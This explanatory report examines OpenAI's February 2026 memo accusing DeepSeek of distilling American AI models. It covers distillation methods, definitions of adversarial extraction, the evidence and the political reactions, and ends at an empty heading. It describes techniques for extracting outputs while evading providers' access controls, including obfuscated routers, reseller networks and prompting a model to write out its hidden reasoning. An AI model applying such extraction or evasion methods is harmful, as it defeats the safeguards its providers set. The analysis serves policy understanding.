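# OpenAI's February 2026 memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling American AI models

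## What is distillation, and who are the parties to the dispute?

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, of training its models on the outputs of American models and hiding how its staff accessed those models. This kind of training is called distillation. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The technique is more than ten years old, and American AI companies routinely use it on their own models.

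OpenAI claims that DeepSeek employees got access to American models, that DeepSeek trained its own models on the outputs, and that this training made them much more capable. Each claim needs its own evidence. A provider can see from its logs who sent requests, but not what happened to the outputs afterwards. Even proof that DeepSeek trained on the outputs would not establish how much its models gained from them.

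### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*KDFP* (2026), a technical paper on distillation methods, traces distillation to 2006 work by Bucilua and colleagues, who generated data with a large model and trained a small one on it. The name and the standard mathematics come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Very large models, or groups of models that vote, predict well but cost too much to run for many users, so the researchers wanted to move what the large model had learned into a small one.

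A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier puts almost all the probability on "BMW", a tiny amount on "garbage truck" and far less on "carrot". The small probabilities show which things the model treats as similar, which an ordinary training label of "BMW" does not. Hinton and his co-authors trained the student on those probabilities as well.

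The conversion from logits to probabilities includes a number T, the temperature:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the logit for answer i and q_i is its probability. Normally T is 1, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. In an example from the paper, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At T = 1, both probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. At T = 20, the same logits give the 3 about half the weight of the 2, and the 7 a little over a third, so the student can learn the difference between them.

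Training then adjusts the student to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and q_i is the student's, both at the same raised temperature. The sum is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's for every answer, including the wrong ones. The last term is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer y a low probability, computed at temperature 1. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal that softened probabilities give. Newer texts such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)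 replace the cross-entropy with a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which differs from it only by an amount the student cannot change.

In the original experiments, a big network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the big one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after the researchers corrected a single setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned to recognize 3s from the probabilities that the big network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

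### When the student's maker sees only text

A language model repeats this kind of classification for each token it writes (a token is a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The 2015 loss therefore also works for language models, but *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) sets out two conditions: the student's maker can read the teacher's full probabilities, and both models split text into the same tokens. The strongest closed models usually meet neither condition. An outside developer reaches them through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model, and gets back text.

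Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had already shown how text alone could serve. They worked on machine translation and applied the loss to whole sentences. Write p(t|s) for the teacher's probability of giving answer t to input s, and q(t|s) for the student's:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t p(t\mid s)\,\log q(t\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p}\big[-\log q(t\mid s)\big]$$

Nobody can compute the sum, because it runs over every possible sentence. But the right-hand side is an average over answers generated by the teacher, so a developer can estimate it by collecting some of those answers and penalising the student whenever it assigns them low probability. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush simplified further and kept one translation per sentence, the most probable that their search could find. In their German-English data,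 that translation accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Their best student still ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

Distillation here is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, using answers from another model, the teacher. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to "black-box" distillation, where the developer sees only the teacher's text. That text carries less information than the teacher's full distribution over possible answers, because each answer is only one sample from it. Each answer also mixes content with the teacher's usual phrasing.

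Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured how much a student gains this way in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). They collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts and trained several smaller models on them. For the largest student, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, plain imitation raised the score on held-out conversations only from 50.0 to 50.6. On three sets of unfamiliar prompts, its score fell on two and stayed level on the third. The researchers then trained an extra model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that passed as the teacher's. This raised the student's score on the held-out conversations to 52.1, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. Another OpenAI model did the scoring, and the test covered only chat replies, so the results are weak evidence about difficult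 mathematics or programming. They do suggest that a student can learn a good deal from text alone, but that training on a strong model's answers does not by itself make the student much better.

### Four uses of a teacher

A developer can use a teacher at several points in training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a teacher in these stages.

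The most direct method is to have the teacher write training data. For example, a developer whose model is poor at database queries could ask the teacher for ten thousand made-up questions about a shop's sales records, each with the correct query, and train the student on the pairs.

A teacher can also supply chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Many American companies hide these from customers because they make such good training material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a way around this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Prompts that it attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

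Using a teacher model to clean data is less conspicuous. A developer who has gathered thousands of worked algebra solutions might ask the teacher to check them, then delete any with mistakes, such as a dropped minus sign.

Finally, the teacher can grade the student's work. For example, the student writes a program, the teacher scores it against a list of criteria (such as two points for the right result and one for handling empty input), and the score becomes the student's reward. A model used this way is called a reward model. Checking a sum takes little ability, but some tasks need a very capable grader, such as CNAS's example of judging whether a whole codebase still works after translation into another programming language. Anthropic reported that the same DeepSeek accounts sent grading requests of this kind.

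When developers use a teacher model only to clean training data or grade answers, the student model does not have to train on any text the teacher wrote. A search of the student's output for the teacher's phrasing could therefore miss both uses.

Press accounts have sometimes defined distillation narrowly. In their Reuters report on the memo, Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) described it as having an older, more powerful model evaluate the quality of a newer model's answers. That definition leaves out training the newer model on text the older model generates, which is what most researchers mean by distillation from a closed model.

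### Ordinary and adversarial use

Most distillation is uncontroversial. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She added that academics commonly distil from commercial models, and that the field largely accepts this so long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Some companies sell distillation as a service. According to CNAS, OpenAI has offered business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions.

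The training procedure is the same in the disputed cases. American companies and officials call distillation adversarial when the teacher's owner has not given permission and, usually, the developer conceals its identity or purpose. Definitions vary. CNAS reserves the term for unauthorised extraction at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" and called the legitimate kind vital to open innovation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition. Its "model extraction attack" includes any unauthorised use of a closed model to train another that breaks terms of service forbidding it, even without false accounts. The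 Center for Data Innovation (2026), another think tank, has criticised this definition as too broad for that reason.

A graduate student who fine-tunes a small model on a chatbot's answers, against the provider's terms, would meet the bill's definition but probably not Kratsios's. The difference matters less for DeepSeek, because OpenAI alleges that it concealed its conduct as well as breached OpenAI's terms. If the allegation is true, the conduct is adversarial under any of these definitions.

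A model consists of its parameters, the numbers set during training, and an API does not provide them. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, a limit that the word "theft" tends to obscure. Distillation can let a developer speed up or skip parts of the work, but the developer still has to build and train its own model.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Select Committee

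OpenAI, a San Francisco company whose chief executive is Sam Altman, develops the GPT models behind ChatGPT. These are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable general-purpose systems available. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its leading models secret and sells access to them. A rival that offers similar ability at a lower price threatens that business, so OpenAI writes about DeepSeek as a competitor as well as a witness. OpenAI also lobbies Congress regularly. In May 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of both chambers, presenting computing capacity as a matter of national security.

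DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. Liang had earlier co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which owns DeepSeek according to press reports, including Fortune (2026). High-Flyer was still DeepSeek's only source of funds when OpenAI sent its memo, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Outside investors have since joined, including the internet company Tencent and the state-owned operator China Mobile, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported. Liang keeps control, and IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates his direct and indirect stake at about 67%. The company became famous outside China with two models, V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Both are open-weight, meaning that anyone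 can download, examine and run them. DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot check directly what the models were trained on.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which received the memo, is a bipartisan committee chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar. It investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send bills to the House floor, so the model theft bill that Moolenaar co-sponsored in April 2026 went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. The Select Committee has long treated AI as a contest between political systems. Moolenaar opened a June 2025 hearing by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the technology, and compared the rivalry to the space race, according to the transcript published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). On the day OpenAI's memo reached him, Moolenaar said that Chinese companies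 had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", as the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

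## What did OpenAI tell the committee?

OpenAI titled its memo "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Reuters and Bloomberg reporters saw copies, and Toner linked to one on Bloomberg's document server in her Senate testimony. This report takes the memo's wording from passages that journalists, researchers and a congressional witness have quoted, not from the full memo.

Seetharaman and Arámburo's Reuters story quotes the memo's two most important sentences. *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, Deccan Chronicle's reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes several more phrases. Mahmood (2026) quotes others in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his April testimony to the Select Committee. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda.

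OpenAI put some claims more firmly than others, and some of the wording in circulation belongs to the people describing the memo.

| Claim | How firmly stated | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tied to DeepSeek employees got round access restrictions, partly through routers | "We have observed" (OpenAI); "suggests" (Bloomberg's paraphrase) | Seetharaman and Arámburo; Deccan Chronicle |
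| DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation | "We also know" (OpenAI) | Seetharaman and Arámburo |
| Networks of unauthorised resellers evade OpenAI's controls | "points to" (Bloomberg's paraphrase) | Deccan Chronicle |
| Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, run "multi-stage pipelines" | A flat accusation, in Mahmood's summary | Mahmood |
| Other Chinese developers and some university labs are distilling too | "consistent with" (Mahmood's paraphrase) | Mahmood |
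| The activity comes mostly from China and occasionally from Russia | "largely tied to" (Bloomberg's paraphrase) | Deccan Chronicle |

### Accounts, routers and code

OpenAI keeps records of who uses its models, so it is best placed to know about access. It wrote that it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers". A router passes requests on to many providers, often under its own credentials, so OpenAI may see the router's account and not the person behind it. OpenAI needed other evidence to link such traffic to DeepSeek. CNAS lists email addresses, credit cards, billing addresses and network addresses among the signals that can identify a requester. OpenAI does not say in the quoted passages which of these it relied on, and "associated with" could mean anything from a company email address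 to a shared payment card.

Bloomberg's paraphrase is more cautious, saying that an internal review "suggests" the accounts used routers to mask their source. Later writers have put OpenAI's claims more strongly. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that DeepSeek employees developed the methods, while OpenAI wrote of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. The difference is small if OpenAI identified the account holders reliably, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

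Even a reliable identification would not prove distillation. OpenAI does not serve users in China, so DeepSeek engineers would have needed a way around the block even if they only wanted to get help with a bug or to compare their own model with GPT on test questions.

OpenAI's claim about code goes further because it includes a purpose. The company wrote that it "knows" DeepSeek employees developed code to query American models and obtain outputs "for distillation". Collecting outputs by program is not suspicious in itself, since every business that builds a product on an API does it. The accusation therefore relies on the stated purpose, and the quoted passages contain no evidence for it. The strength of OpenAI's evidence would depend on whether it had, for example, read the code, heard about it from someone at DeepSeek, or guessed its purpose from the pattern of requests.

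The same sentence refers to "U.S. AI models" in general. OpenAI's logs cover only its own models, so if it knows that DeepSeek's code also queried Claude or Gemini, it must have learned this from another source. OpenAI does not name one in the passages that reporters have published.

OpenAI also complained of networks of "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services". Bloomberg describes these networks as a general problem and quotes nothing from OpenAI that identifies DeepSeek as a customer. The next day, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) published a brief, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), which attributes a stronger accusation to OpenAI, that DeepSeek relied on resellers.

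### From reasoning traces to pipelines

OpenAI told the committee that distillation methods had become more elaborate. In the early cases, outside developers mainly wanted chains of thought. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users partly for this reason, but Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune just after R1's release, noted that o1's visible step-by-step answers might be enough to help train a rival. By February 2026 OpenAI was describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". According to Mahmood, it reported that outside developers were using its models to filter data and simulate human feedback, as well as to produce training examples.

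A developer ordinarily pays people to compare pairs of answers from its model, then trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This is expensive, and a strong model can make the same comparisons far more cheaply. A developer that wanted a better bug-fixing model could use GPT to write a few thousand broken programs with their repairs, discard the repairs that don't work, and later choose the better of two attempts by the new model.

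In OpenAI's logs, those would look like three different kinds of request. OpenAI can read each request, but it can't see the developer's own computers, where the requests are joined into a pipeline, so it has to infer that they belong together. That inference is reasonable if the same group of accounts sends all three kinds in bulk and in order, and much weaker if the requests come from unrelated accounts. None of the quoted passages includes an example that would let a reader judge how strong the inference is.

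CNAS quotes OpenAI describing the Chinese effort as a "maturing ecosystem" and reports that OpenAI saw evasion methods change as it added protections. OpenAI was thus partly admitting to Congress that the countermeasures it had spent the previous year on had not stopped the activity.

### Other developers

DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer named in the quoted passages, but OpenAI also complained about others. Mahmood quotes it as referring to "several major Chinese LLM [large language model] providers" and some university research labs. He describes their behaviour as consistent with illegal distillation, though "consistent with" and "illegal" are his words, not OpenAI's. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the providers and labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" to someone building a competitor.

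Neither phrase amounts to an accusation that these organisations trained models on the outputs. Suppose a university group sends ten thousand mathematics problems to GPT and stores the answers. It may be preparing training data or measuring how often GPT answers correctly, and the logs would look much the same either way. Even if the group is distilling, it may be doing non-commercial research of a kind the field accepts.

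OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its own rule. The Deep View reported that the memo acknowledged legitimate uses of distillation but objected to customers using OpenAI's outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models". This restriction is a condition OpenAI sets for its customers, and breaking it is not automatically a crime. OpenAI acts on suspicion when it enforces the rule. Reuters reported that the company removes users who "appear" to be distilling its models to develop rivals.

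In September 2026, OpenAI publicly accused a second Chinese company, the Kimi developer Moonshot, of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It is unclear from the wording of the February memo whether Moonshot was among the providers OpenAI meant.

The claim about Russia has even less detail to support it. Bloomberg reports only that OpenAI tied distillation largely to China "and occasionally Russia", based on activity it had seen on its platform. The coverage names no Russian company or laboratory. If OpenAI judged origin by network address, it may have located only a proxy server, whose user could be elsewhere.

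### R1 or its successor?

Press reports differ on which DeepSeek model the accusation concerns. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was extracting results from American models to train the next generation of R1. Mahmood attributed R1 itself to distillation. Reuters did not name a model as the product.

The phrase about the next generation is in Bloomberg's own words, but it is a fair inference from what OpenAI wrote. Both agencies quote OpenAI as describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities that American developers had built. If the efforts were ongoing in February 2026, they had continued long after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Outputs that DeepSeek collected after that release cannot have gone into the original R1, but they could have gone into the updated R1 of mid-2025 or the major new model that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing. The sentence about code, at least as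 Reuters quotes it, is undated and could refer to work before R1, after it, or both.

The charge about R1 itself is older. OpenAI began raising it privately soon after the model's release, according to the same Bloomberg story. When Mahmood told the committee that DeepSeek had used distillation to create R1, he cited DeepSeek's paper, press reports, and a 2025 report in which the Select Committee called unlawful distillation "highly likely". He did not cite the February memo for that point. AIGazine, a minor news site, reports that OpenAI mentioned R1 in the memo, but as a sign of how fast China was advancing.

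FDD described OpenAI as alleging that DeepSeek had continued stealing from ChatGPT over the past year, and presented this as building on the earlier claims about R1. In the quoted sentences, OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of conduct that continued after R1. The accusation therefore concerns mainly R1's successors and adds no new evidence about how DeepSeek made R1. Combining the two charges is still understandable, and OpenAI gave no sign of withdrawing the earlier one.

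### The evidence OpenAI disclosed

In the published passages, OpenAI does not say how many accounts it linked to DeepSeek, when they were active, how many exchanges they ran, or which of its models they queried. The full memo probably does not contain these details either. A CNAS paper that estimates the scale of distillation draws on the memo, but gives volumes only for the campaigns that Anthropic and Google reported. Toner, who compared the three companies' disclosures for the Senate, called Anthropic's the most detailed.

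A few hundred exchanges from DeepSeek accounts would fit engineers trying out a competitor's product. Several million, with the same kinds of prompt repeated across many accounts, would be hard to explain except as data collection. OpenAI's published wording gives no numbers, so it fits either case. Dates would also help, because an investigator could compare them with DeepSeek's releases. The names of the models queried would show whether DeepSeek had access to OpenAI's strongest systems or only to cheaper ones.

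OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving such details out. If it had explained how it traced the accounts, DeepSeek would have learned what to change. Totals would have revealed much less, and Anthropic published its own eleven days later, reporting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts for three Chinese companies combined.

Without DeepSeek's internal data, it would be hard to prove that DeepSeek trained on the outputs it collected, as Nolan had pointed out a year earlier. OpenAI claimed that employees intended to use the outputs "for distillation." Developers who gather training data presumably train with it, but they may also discard it because it is poor, or use it in an experiment that never reaches a released model.

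The phrase "free-ride" also implies that DeepSeek gained substantially from distillation. The quoted passages contain no evidence of this, such as a comparison of DeepSeek's models before and after or an estimate of what the outputs were worth. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but she told the senators that public information does not make clear how much distillation contributes to their progress.

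OpenAI's account deserves more weight on access than on the other two questions, because the company monitors its platform for misuse and could see attempts at evasion for itself. But it has a stake in the matter, and nobody outside the company has inspected its records.

### Power, growth and requests to government

OpenAI wrote to the committee about more than distillation. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, OpenAI also said that China was adding ten times as much new electricity generating capacity as the United States. It reported that ChatGPT was growing by around ten per cent a month, which is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek had copied anything. OpenAI also raised political censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot and the loss of safeguards in distilled models.

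The timing helped the memo get attention. OpenAI sent it five days before Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, and AIGazine reports that the company told the committee to expect new Chinese models around the holiday. FDD noted that Chinese state media were already celebrating a coming wave of releases from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. Because the warning came before these releases, lawmakers could readily attribute any strong result to distillation, whether or not it contributed.

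The memo came after President Trump moved, at the end of 2025, to let Nvidia sell China its H200 processors, which are about 18 months behind its best. Bloomberg's report on the memo also mentioned concern in Washington that better chips would speed up DeepSeek's progress. FDD made the link more directly, describing distillation as China's way around American export controls. Those who want tighter controls could use the memo as evidence that DeepSeek's success did not prove the existing ones futile.

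OpenAI's requests were mild compared with its accusations. In a passage quoted by Mahmood, it asked the government to work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". Just Security, which argues for sanctions, says OpenAI also asked for intelligence sharing, and regards these as defensive measures that would not deter anyone. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer them. It wants to keep allowing some kinds of distillation, which Mahmood, citing the memo, says makes a ban harder to enforce. It would also lose customers if access were broadly restricted.

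OpenAI also had a larger interest as DeepSeek's competitor. Bloomberg reported that widespread distillation could threaten the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have invested billions of dollars in infrastructure. OpenAI had used the political framing before, in March 2025, when it urged the White House to make sure that American AI "built on democratic principles" prevailed over what it called the autocratic AI of the Chinese Communist Party. This doesn't make the observations about DeepSeek's accounts false, but it gave OpenAI reason to describe them in the most alarming terms they could support.

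### The first week

Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, responded the same day. He called the conduct "part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill", and predicted that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models. He was blaming the Communist Party for what OpenAI, in the sentences that reporters quoted, had attributed to a company's employees. He also treated the older charge about R1 as settled, saying that Chinese companies had ripped off OpenAI "to build DeepSeek". His committee had already reached much the same view in its 2025 report.

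In its brief of 13 February, FDD used the memo to argue for more staff and steadier funding at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which it describes as the federal agency chiefly responsible for AI security. FDD also wrote that routers had allowed DeepSeek's models to train on ChatGPT, turning OpenAI's observation about access into a claim about training. News coverage often did the same. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026), published on 16 February, reported that OpenAI had told Congress that DeepSeek used unauthorised distillation to boost its models' capabilities. This summary combines access, training and benefit into a single allegation.

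The Deep View was more careful, writing that if OpenAI and Google were right, Chinese models might differ from American ones mainly in lacking their safeguards. Google's threat intelligence group had published a report on attempts to clone Gemini on the same day as OpenAI's memo, but it didn't name any company. The Decoder mocked the complaints. It opened its item by saying that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft, and added "yes, you read that right", a reference to disputes over the material American companies had used to train their own models.

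DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters, and DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. Failing to respond on the day a story runs is weak evidence of guilt. OpenAI declined to discuss the memo, so reporters could not ask it how many accounts it had found or how it had traced them.

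## Why had OpenAI suspected DeepSeek since January 2025?

OpenAI's suspicion began before DeepSeek released R1. In the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw a group extracting a large amount of data from OpenAI's models through the API. The researchers believed the group might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg made the episode public on 29 January 2025 in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), citing sources who stayed anonymous because the matter was confidential.

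### Microsoft's observations in late 2024

Bloomberg described the group as "exfiltrating" data, which here meant answers from OpenAI's models. In computer security, the word usually means taking files out of a system after a break-in, but Bloomberg's sources did not allege a break-in. They thought the activity might breach OpenAI's terms of service or show that the group was evading limits on how much data it could obtain. A group can evade such limits by, for example, spreading its requests over many accounts so that none reaches its limit.

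The link to DeepSeek was tentative. Bloomberg gave no figure for the volume, did not name the models the group had queried, and did not explain what connected the group to the company. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1 in January 2025, so outputs from the autumn could have been used to train either model, though the dates alone cannot show that they were.

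Microsoft and OpenAI acted on the suspicion at the time by blocking accounts. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* drew on Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Windows Central also dated the blocking to 2024 and traced the investigation to Bloomberg's original story, so the reports describe one episode. If the companies were already closing accounts in 2024, OpenAI did not invent the suspicion to explain away DeepSeek's success.

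Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, but it also offered R1 to its own customers soon after the release, as Mok noted in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. That would be an odd choice if Microsoft was certain that DeepSeek had built R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though it may simply have been following demand.

### R1 and the first accusations

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It said the model matched or beat leading American products on a range of tests and had cost a fraction as much to build. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 18%, wiping out $589 billion of its market value. Bloomberg put the total loss across AI-related technology companies at almost $1 trillion. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day.

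Investors were asking whether AI developers needed as many expensive chips as previously assumed. OpenAI had a lot at stake because, days earlier, the White House had announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

If DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, OpenAI had already paid part of R1's real cost. Windows Central observed that proof of distillation would make DeepSeek's low-cost claims less impressive. American companies therefore had a reason to welcome the accusation, whether or not it was true.

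David Sacks, President Trump's new "AI and crypto czar", said on Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models", and that he did not think OpenAI was very happy about it. He did not describe the evidence. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, presented the remark as referring to evidence that OpenAI held. Sacks's quoted words do not make clear whose evidence he meant, but OpenAI is the most likely source, because it had the account records and began raising its concerns privately soon after R1's release.

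Sacks was less definite elsewhere. He called intellectual property theft "possible", according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). He also told Fox News that DeepSeek was "squeezing more juice" out of older chips, which gives its engineers some credit. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry but also "very much a positive development".

OpenAI was more careful than Sacks. In a statement, it said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and promised to share information as it learned more. It told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to the summary in Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). OpenAI was therefore more certain that its models had been distilled than that DeepSeek was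 responsible.

OpenAI told Fortune that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" leading American models, and that it had worked with Microsoft to identify such attempts and revoke the accounts responsible. It did not say that any of those accounts belonged to DeepSeek. When asked about evidence against DeepSeek in particular, OpenAI declined to give details.

Much of this caution was missing from the headlines. Semafor wrote in its headline that OpenAI "accuses" DeepSeek, but in the statement below it, OpenAI had said only that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models.

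### The March submission to the White House

Six weeks later, OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to tell the government more, because the White House was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) submitted OpenAI's proposal on 13 March 2025. He discussed DeepSeek several times but did not mention distillation, the blocked accounts or Microsoft's observations.

Lehane treated R1 mainly as a sign of how close the competition had become. He wrote that its reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

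He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", without citing evidence for either. A month later, the Select Committee, itself critical of DeepSeek, found instead that Liang Wenfeng controlled the company through his majority stake in a partnership that owned 99% of it. The committee did consider DeepSeek's links to the state significant, including its location in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou.

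Lehane complained in his submission that DeepSeek's models gave instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft more readily than American models did. In that context, he wrote that the Communist Party regards violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw". The remark could be mistaken for an accusation of copying, but it concerned what DeepSeek's models would tell their users.

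Lehane marked the document as approved for public release and free of confidential information, which may explain why he left out the investigation. OpenAI may also have found it awkward to complain about a competitor training on its outputs while asking the government, in the same submission, to protect American developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works. The submission shows how OpenAI wanted the US government to think about DeepSeek, but it contains no new evidence that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

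### The committee's report of April 2025

The House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, under Moolenaar and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. Most of the report is about user data, censorship and Nvidia chips, and about a page discusses distillation. The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to imitate leading American models.

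The committee's summary wrote of "unlawful" distillation and of "stealing", but the full discussion was headed "Potential Unauthorized Distillation". The committee did not name a law that DeepSeek had broken, and the only rules it cited in the full discussion were OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to develop competing models with its outputs or to extract data by automated means.

The House Select Committee on the CCP dropped the qualification in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), and stated that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material. The committee's Democrats kept the word "likely" in their version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

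The committee gave details about how DeepSeek gained access that OpenAI and Microsoft had not made public. It wrote that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases and bought "dozens of accounts", paying through a network of international banking channels to hide who they were. It cited no source for this, but said it had met a number of American industry leaders, who expressed "high confidence" that the conduct had occurred. Any who came from companies other than OpenAI may have had their own evidence, but the committee did not name the leaders or describe what they knew.

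OpenAI is the only company the committee quoted on the subject. The discussion's two footnotes cite a letter from OpenAI, on file with the committee, and OpenAI's terms of use. Claims Journal (2025) noted the day after publication that the committee had cited testimony from OpenAI. So although the finding has the authority of a congressional investigation, the evidence readers can trace comes from OpenAI, the company making the complaint.

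In its January statement, OpenAI had said only that it was "reviewing indications", but in that letter it wrote that "we found" misconduct by DeepSeek employees. It said the employees had bypassed guardrails in its models to extract reasoning outputs, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI also saw reasoning structures and phrases in R1 that matched the behaviour of its own models. It thought DeepSeek had probably also used leading open-source models to generate training data.

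The claim about grading and filtering is the most informative about training. OpenAI called both key steps in developing a model, though it could not tell from its records whether the filtered data went into R1.

OpenAI was more guarded about the reasoning outputs. It wrote that they "can be used" for distillation, which leaves open whether DeepSeek used them that way. The resemblance between R1's phrasing and that of OpenAI's models is a different kind of evidence, because it comes from the finished model and not from account records. Outsiders can look for it too, since R1 is open-weight. But R1's training data may also have come from the open-source models that OpenAI mentioned, which OpenAI's terms of use do not cover.

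OpenAI did not estimate how much any of this had helped DeepSeek. It told the committee that DeepSeek, not an American laboratory, was the first company to deploy a model replicating its o-series reasoning models. DeepSeek could have been first because it copied o1, or because its researchers worked out how to build such a model sooner than their American competitors did.

The committee mentioned distillation in only one of its recommendations, where it asked a federal agency to develop security standards against distillation and other risks. Export controls and chip smuggling take up far more of the list.

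### Later accounts of the same evidence

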